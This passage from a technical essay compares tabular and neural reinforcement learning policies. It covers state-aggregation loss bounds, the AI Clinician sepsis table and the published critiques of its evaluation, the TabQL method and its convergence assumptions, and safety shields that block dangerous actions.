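Choosing a safe action at every step doesn't guarantee a safe run, because small deviations can add up. To prove something about many steps, a tool also needs a model of how the environment responds, or at least limits on its response. It then calculates which states the agent could be in after each step. These bounds are never quite exact, and the excess compounds. If each step makes the range of possible positions 10% too wide, the range is about 117 times too wide after 50 steps.

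Networks with a memory are even harder to check. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods cannot verify them effectively. One approach replaces the memory with a finite number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the memory. The channels of the Sokoban network, for example, hold 9,600 numbers on a 10 by 10 board.

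### Does the form of the policy matter?

Large tables are hard to read and small networks can be easy to read, so being a table does not make a policy interpretable. The hillside robot's policy became easy to grasp only after it shrank from dozens of rows to five nodes, and those nodes had to refer to something a person recognises, such as the top edge. A tree that tested whether pixel 3,412 is brighter than 90 would not help anyone. For their Atari games, Kohler and colleagues gave the policies lists of object positions instead of pixels.

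A network can also contain readable rules if it is small and its inputs have names. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small networks directly, without any training. For a whole number f, such as the amount of fuel left, two units can calculate

max(0, f − 2) − max(0, f − 3)

which is 1 if f is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. A further unit can combine two such conditions by adding them and subtracting 1, so that the result is 1 only if both hold. "If there are at least 3 units of fuel and a passenger on board, drive to the destination" then becomes a handful of weights, and someone who knows the trick can read the rule back from them. On three small problems, all 18 networks reached the best possible probability of success, as a model checker confirmed. Networks that learn by gradient descent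 have no reason to end up with weights this tidy.

A policy that is nearly always right still needs checking. In a test with a safety rule about fuel reserves, one network followed the rule before a repair but broke it afterwards, even though it then chose the optimal action in 98.4% of the listed states. The language model needed another round of corrections to make the network follow the rule again.

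Someone investigating a single accident can use a table to look up the state that preceded it and compare the values of all the actions. A DQN also outputs a value for each action, so a table has little advantage here. The table is easier to repair, though, because one entry can be changed without changing the others.

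## Is there a middle ground?

Linear and low-rank MDPs, SQIRL, and decision trees that imitate a network, all discussed above, are compromises between tables and networks. Three others keep a table, or something like one, inside the system. The first merges similar states until a table is small enough. The second estimates values from a short table of recent experience that a network has labelled. The third lets a network choose the actions while a program that has analysed a finite model blocks the dangerous ones.

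### Merging similar states

In the original corridor with γ = 0.9, moving up is worth 0.73 in s2 and 0.81 in s3, and moving down is worth 0.90 and 1.00. Since the values are close, the two squares could share a row, which would cut the table from six entries to four. This is called state aggregation. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a version that merges states only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. Merging s2 and s3 would require an ε of at least 0.10.

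The agent then solves the smaller problem and uses the resulting policy in the original one. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that this costs at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because errors accumulate both in the table's entries and in the agent's choices. A merged row averages over its states, so its entries can be wrong by ε, and backups add discounted errors from later steps, for a total of ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). If one action's entry is too high by that amount and another's is too low by the same amount, the agent can pick an action that is worse by 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

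| Merging error ε | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| *Highest possible return* | *10* | *100* |

A bound on lost return is useless once it reaches the highest possible return, because no policy can lose more than that. This happens when ε reaches 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, which are 0.5% and 0.005% of the highest return.

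The bound can also be much larger than the actual loss. It is 20 for the merger of s2 and s3, but that merger loses nothing because "down" is the best action in both squares. Even a table with a single row for all three squares would work. If the agent spends equal time in each, that row ends up with 0.50 for "up" and 0.83 for "down". But the bound for this merger is 162, because "up" is worth 0 in s1 and 0.81 in s3.

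Calculating ε requires the optimal Q-values, which the agent is still trying to learn. One could instead merge states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which are easier to estimate. But the bound for that method also grows with the number of states. With 10,000 states and γ = 0.9, it is useless even if the merged states differ by only a millionth. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) derives a bound from Bellman errors, which a program can compute without the optimal values. Its algorithm splits or merges regions during learning to reduce the estimated loss.

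Two states can also each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. The values of "down" in the corridor are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, so neighbouring squares differ by at most 0.1, but the two ends differ by 0.19. A program that merges states pair by pair can therefore group states that are quite different. *Accelerating Monte Carlo Tree Search with Probability Tree State Abstraction* (2023) analyses this problem for search trees.

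Q-learning still converges when groups of states share table entries, provided the agent gathers its data with a fixed policy that keeps visiting every group. Merging states only averages their values, so the Bellman update remains a contraction, as it does with the averaging features that Wang studied. The amount of data needed depends on the number of groups instead of states. But the learned values depend on how often the agent visits each state within a group, and if states in the same group need different actions, more data will not help the agent tell them apart.

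### 750 kinds of patient

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, applies this approach to sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree on how much of each to give and when.

The developers built the table from hospital records:

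1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour steps, and summarise each step with 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
2. Sort the summaries into 750 groups with a clustering algorithm, which puts similar ones together. These groups are the states.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 combinations. These are the actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, and ignore transitions that occur fewer than five times.
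5. Find the best policy for the resulting MDP, with a reward of 100 for survival, −100 for death, and γ = 0.99.

The table has 18,750 state-action pairs. The training data contained 13,666 patients with about 14 steps each, which is roughly 10 steps per pair if the steps were spread evenly. More states would have described patients more precisely but left less data for each state, so the developers used fewer than 1,000 states.

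The clustering groups patients into states by their measurements, so nobody knows how much Q-values differ within a state. With γ = 0.99 and returns between −100 and 100, the aggregation bound is useful only if ε is below 0.01. Patients in the same state would then need survival chances within about 0.005 percentage points of each other under each of the 25 treatments. The bound is too conservative for such short episodes, but patients in the same state surely differ by far more than that.

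Using records from 128 other intensive care units, the developers estimated an average return of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. If discounting is ignored, these returns correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the suggested ones also had the lowest mortality. The system recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors had given them 17% of the time. Such a large fall in deaths from changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, so the estimate's credibility depends heavily on how the developers calculated it.

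### Judging a policy that nobody followed

No patient had been treated by the AI Clinician, so the developers evaluated it using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose divided by the probability that doctors would. For this calculation, the developers had the policy choose its suggested action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 actions. Other things being equal, a single step at which the doctor chose differently therefore cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

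If doctors agreed with the policy at 30% of steps, and each step were independent of the others, only one patient in 21 million would be treated as the policy suggests at all 14 steps. In practice, matches are not independent, because a stable patient may need no drugs at any step, and a policy that suggests none will match at every step.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a warning sign in the published results, where a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the developers' 500 versions of the model. Jeter and colleagues argue that importance sampling gives almost no weight to very sick patients if the AI policy would have treated them differently, so deaths despite good care count against the doctors but not the AI.

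They also criticised the states. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within four hours, the summary may show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor. The program could then learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. A state also doesn't show whether the pressure is rising or falling, which can matter for treatment.

Jeter and colleagues then built their own version with data from 5,366 patients. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weak evidence about the original system, because their version used one-hour steps and included only patients who had received both treatments.

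In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that this explains the AI Clinician's score. Its policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do, so it doesn't simply favour withholding treatment. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how large the bias is for a policy that matches doctors on some patients but not others.

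They also simulated 2.5 million patients with the transition table. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average episode length also matched almost exactly. But the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatments, so the test shows that the table reproduces what happened on average, not that it predicts what would happen under different doses. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the suggested action. In the other 237, there was even less evidence about that action's effects.

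The two groups also disagreed about interpretability. Komorowski and colleagues had trained a separate model to show which measurements mattered most for giving each drug. Jeter and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain any individual recommendation, and the developers agreed that it doesn't make the system interpretable for individual patients. Someone can look up the entry for state 517, but that number only labels a cluster in 48 dimensions.

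### Networks for sepsis, and newer evidence

A network can take the measurements directly, without the 750 groups. Some of the same researchers had tried this before the AI Clinician appeared. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues trained a deep model on continuous patient data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used a variant of DQN and concluded that its policies were interpretable and could improve on those of doctors.

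*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) found that deep reinforcement learning was sensitive to every choice it tested in how researchers prepare the data and build the model. *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* uses a distributional method because more is known about its convergence, but a better learning algorithm can't make up for information missing from the records.

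The main gap is in the doctors' reasons for choosing treatments. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. Suppose that half the patients in one state look gravely ill to an experienced doctor, although their measurements are the same as the others'. Of the gravely ill, 50% die without a drug and 40% with it. Of the others, 10% die without it and 8% with it. If doctors give the drug only to the gravely ill, the records show 40% deaths with the drug and 10% without. Both a table and a network would learn from these records that the drug quadruples the death rate, although it lowers the death rate in both groups. More data would only increase their confidence in this error.

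The records may also contain too little variety in treatment. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, trained models to predict how the severity of a patient's sepsis would change. Including the doctors' actions did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that doctors may treat similar patients too much alike for the effects of treatment to be visible. If so, it is hard to learn from the data which of 25 treatments is best.

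The choice of four-hour steps matters too. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got the best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours when they evaluated all policies against the same model of doctors' behaviour. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested policies in a gridworld and a diabetes simulator, where the true outcome of every decision is available. Training on records cut into fixed intervals made the policies much worse in live use, and standard evaluation on past data could fail to detect this. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* warns that such falsely optimistic evaluations could lead to unjustified clinical trials.

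Attempts to move the AI Clinician closer to clinical use have produced little evidence that it helps patients. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, examined whether it could be useful in emergency departments, where staff often make pivotal decisions about sepsis before a patient reaches intensive care. *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), a study of the system running in real time in intensive care, was planned to include 64 participants and finish by June 2023, but its registry entry lists its status as unknown. Even a completed study of that size could not have shown an effect on survival, because detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 15% usually takes about 900 patients in each group.

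For now, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises doctors to treat the output of most such algorithms as hypotheses, not prescriptions. Because the AI Clinician used a table, critics could easily examine its assumptions (the 750 states, the four-hour steps and the 25 actions) one by one, which would be harder with a network that combines them all.

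### From episodic memory to TabQL

A system can also use a table to supplement a network. Episodic control, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, stores the highest return the agent has received after each action in each remembered state. It estimates an action's value in a new state by averaging the stored values from the most similar remembered states. A single success can therefore change the agent's behaviour immediately, whereas DQN might need many gradient steps. But the highest return is a bad estimate when outcomes are random. If an action returns 10 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, its average return is 0.1, but the memory eventually holds 10. Neural episodic control, from 2017, moves stored values gradually towards new estimates and trains a network to determine which states are similar.

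Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TabQL*, replace this averaging with a tabular foundation model. This is a large network that other researchers have trained on millions of artificial tables, so that it can predict a missing value in a table it has never seen. TabQL uses one of two such models, TabPFN or TabDPT, and never changes its weights:

1. During a warm-up period, an ordinary DQN plays and learns. The program stores every step together with the DQN's Q-value for the action taken.
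2. After the warm-up, the program puts the most recent steps into a table called the context, leaving out those that fail a quality check. The model uses the state and action in each row as inputs and the DQN's Q-value as the label.
3. The pretrained model reads the context and predicts a Q-value for each action in the current state.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional exploration. The program stores the new step with a new label from the DQN, which continues to train.

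The pretrained model can improve on the DQN by smoothing out its errors. Suppose the DQN's estimates for "down" in the three squares of the corridor are 0.75, 0.94 and 0.97, and the true values are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. A straight line fitted to the estimates gives about 0.78, 0.89 and 1.00, which is closer to the true value in every square. TabPFN can fit much more complicated patterns than a line. But if all three estimates were too low by 0.2, the line would also be too low by 0.2.

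Liu and colleagues tested TabQL with five seeds on three gridworlds (Taxi, CliffWalking and FrozenLake) and on the cart-pole task. On the gridworlds, DQN and two of its variants needed about ten times as much experience as TabQL to reach similar scores. Tabular Q-learning eventually solved Taxi and CliffWalking but took much longer than TabQL. On the cart-pole task, the version of TabQL with TabPFN reached the maximum score of 500 well before the DQN variants.

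TabQL's scores typically jumped soon after the switch to the pretrained model, so the timing of the switch is crucial. On Taxi, agents that switched after 3,000 steps stayed stuck with a poor policy, even though the DQN kept learning. Those that switched after 5,000 steps or more reliably reached the best returns. The best time to switch differs between tasks, and Liu and colleagues leave it as a hyperparameter. The rival methods used standard settings, so tuning may account for part of TabQL's advantage.

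They also describe a rule for switching automatically, which requires at least 20 of the last 30 episodes to score above a threshold. In tasks with frequent rewards, the threshold is the median score of those 30 episodes. At most 15 episodes can score above that median, so the rule as printed could never trigger a switch in these tasks.

### What does TabQL's proof assume?

The convergence theorem has three main assumptions:

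- Each prediction is within a fixed error of a Bellman backup of the previous predictions.
- With high probability, the predictions are close to the optimal Q-values.
- The context contains enough steps from the current state, or from similar ones.

The model's predictions don't use the rewards and next states that a backup is computed from, so they can resemble a backup only to the extent that the DQN's labels already do. The second assumption is close to what the theorem is meant to prove. The third can hold in a small gridworld such as Taxi, where ten steps from each of the 500 states would fit into a buffer of 5,000. The third assumption fails when the agent rarely revisits a state, and Liu and colleagues expect TabQL to do no better than its DQN in that case.

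With enough experience, the theorem limits the loss of the final policy to about

2γ (e₁ + e₂) / (1 − γ)²

where e₁ is the error of the pretrained model and e₂ the largest error in the DQN's labels. If the pretrained model is perfect, the labels are wrong by up to 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 1.8. For an agent that simply follows a DQN with the same error, the standard bound is 2γ/(1 − γ) times 0.01, or 0.18. So the theorem gives TabQL a weaker guarantee than the DQN it learns from, and it can't explain why TabQL did better in the experiments. Smoothing is a more likely reason.

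The bound on the amount of experience depends even more heavily on the DQN. For γ = 0.9, it guarantees Q-values within 1 of the optimal ones only if the labels are already within about 0.03. Its apparent advantage over DQN also disappears if the agent explores all state-action pairs equally.

Liu and colleagues describe the DQN as a temporary teacher and report that TabQL becomes less sensitive to the teacher's accuracy once the context covers enough of the task. But the failed runs on Taxi show that TabQL can't recover if the teacher is too poor when the switch happens. In another experiment, the pretrained model worked without a DQN running alongside it and did well from starting positions it had not seen. However, its context came from 50 DQN agents that had already solved the task.

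### Blocking dangerous actions

Deep agents also need protection against disastrous actions during training, and neither merged states nor TabQL provides that protection. A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. It uses a finite model of only what matters for safety, so the network can still use camera images or any other input.

If an accident must never happen, the shield requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It marks all accident states as unsafe, then keeps marking any state in which every action might lead to an unsafe state, until there are no more to mark. In the remaining states, it allows only actions that are certain to avoid unsafe states. In a dry corridor where the top exit leads to a dangerous staircase, the shield blocks "up" in s1 and allows everything else.

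In the slippery corridor, where one move in five goes in the opposite direction, every action carries some risk. The shield can then calculate the probability that the agent ends up on the staircase if it takes a given action once and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 81.2% | 24.7% |
| s2 | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| s3 | 4.7% | 1.2% |

Suppose the agent starts in s3 and the designer accepts a total risk of 10%. Allowing every action with a risk below 10% doesn't keep the total within this limit, because the risks in the table assume safe behaviour after the first move. This rule permits "up" in s3 and only "down" in s2, so an agent that goes up every time it is in s3 has a total risk of 16%. To keep the total at 10%, the shield has to account for the whole policy. For example, if the agent always goes down from s1 and s2, it may go up from s3 at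 most five times in six. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with shields meant to guarantee such limits.

If the model is right, the guarantee holds whatever the network does, including during training. The network's values may still diverge, but the agent won't exceed the accepted risk. The agent may also play badly, because a shield doesn't guarantee any reward. Removing the shield after training can be dangerous, since an agent that has never experienced a blocked action's consequences may not have learned to avoid it.

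### When the model is uncertain

Most shields require knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates a range for each of these probabilities from data and computes the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The true system then meets the safety limit during and after learning, with a chosen level of confidence.

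Suppose the agent has slipped in 20 of 100 moves. A 95% confidence interval for the chance of slipping is about 12% to 28%. At 28%, even an agent that starts in s2 and always goes down reaches the staircase 13% of the time, so a shield with a 10% limit could not approve any policy. If the agent slips in 2,000 of 10,000 moves, the upper end of the interval is 20.8%, the risk falls to 6.5%, and the shield can approve the policy. With more data the shield blocks fewer actions, but the first few thousand moves have to be collected somewhere safe, such as a similar floor without a staircase.

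A shield can work with a network of almost any size, but the finite model has to be small enough to analyse. Gross, and Kinská and colleagues, typically analysed models with tens or hundreds of thousands of states. Gross's check of the bridge-maintenance network had to cover only the states that one fixed policy could reach, but a shield also has to assess alternative actions, so it may have to cover every state in the model.

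The safety rule may concern only a small part of a larger problem. The company with ten warehouses has ten billion possible states, but if one warehouse stores medicine that must never run out, and its deliveries don't depend on the others, the shield has to cover only that warehouse's ten states. This doesn't work if all the warehouses share the same trucks. A program can also compute the shield while the agent is running, looking only a few moves ahead. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, five moves give at most 32,768 sequences to check. But the agent could then enter a state where it can't avoid breaking the rule on the sixth move.

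A shield can't correct errors in the model it relies on. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* applies model checking to sepsis treatment. If a model shows a drug causing deaths only because doctors gave it to the sickest patients, a shield based on that model would block a helpful treatment, and the resulting policy would be classed as safe.

### The three methods compared

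| | Merged states | TabQL | Shield around a deep policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee kept | Convergence, with a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² | An error bound, if the DQN and the pretrained model are already accurate | A limit on the risk of accidents, but no guarantee about reward |
| Size of problem reached | 48 variables per patient, reduced to 750 states | Gridworlds of up to 500 states, and a task with four continuous variables | Any size of network, but a safety model of perhaps hundreds of thousands of states |
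| Settings added | Number of groups, measure of similarity, length of a time step | Length of the warm-up, size of the context, quality check and update schedule, in addition to DQN's own settings | Safety rule, accepted risk, and confidence level if the model is learned |
| Readability | Every row is visible, but a group may have no obvious meaning | The recent steps are visible, but not how the pretrained model combines them | The blocked actions have a clear reason, but the network's choice among the others doesn't |

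A shield for a robot often merges states as well, because positions and speeds are continuous and the safety model is finite. If the edge of a staircase runs through the middle of a square on the robot's map, a careful designer treats the whole square as unsafe. This keeps the guarantee but also blocks the half where the robot could safely stand. Smaller squares waste less space but increase the number of states, as narrower bins do in any table.
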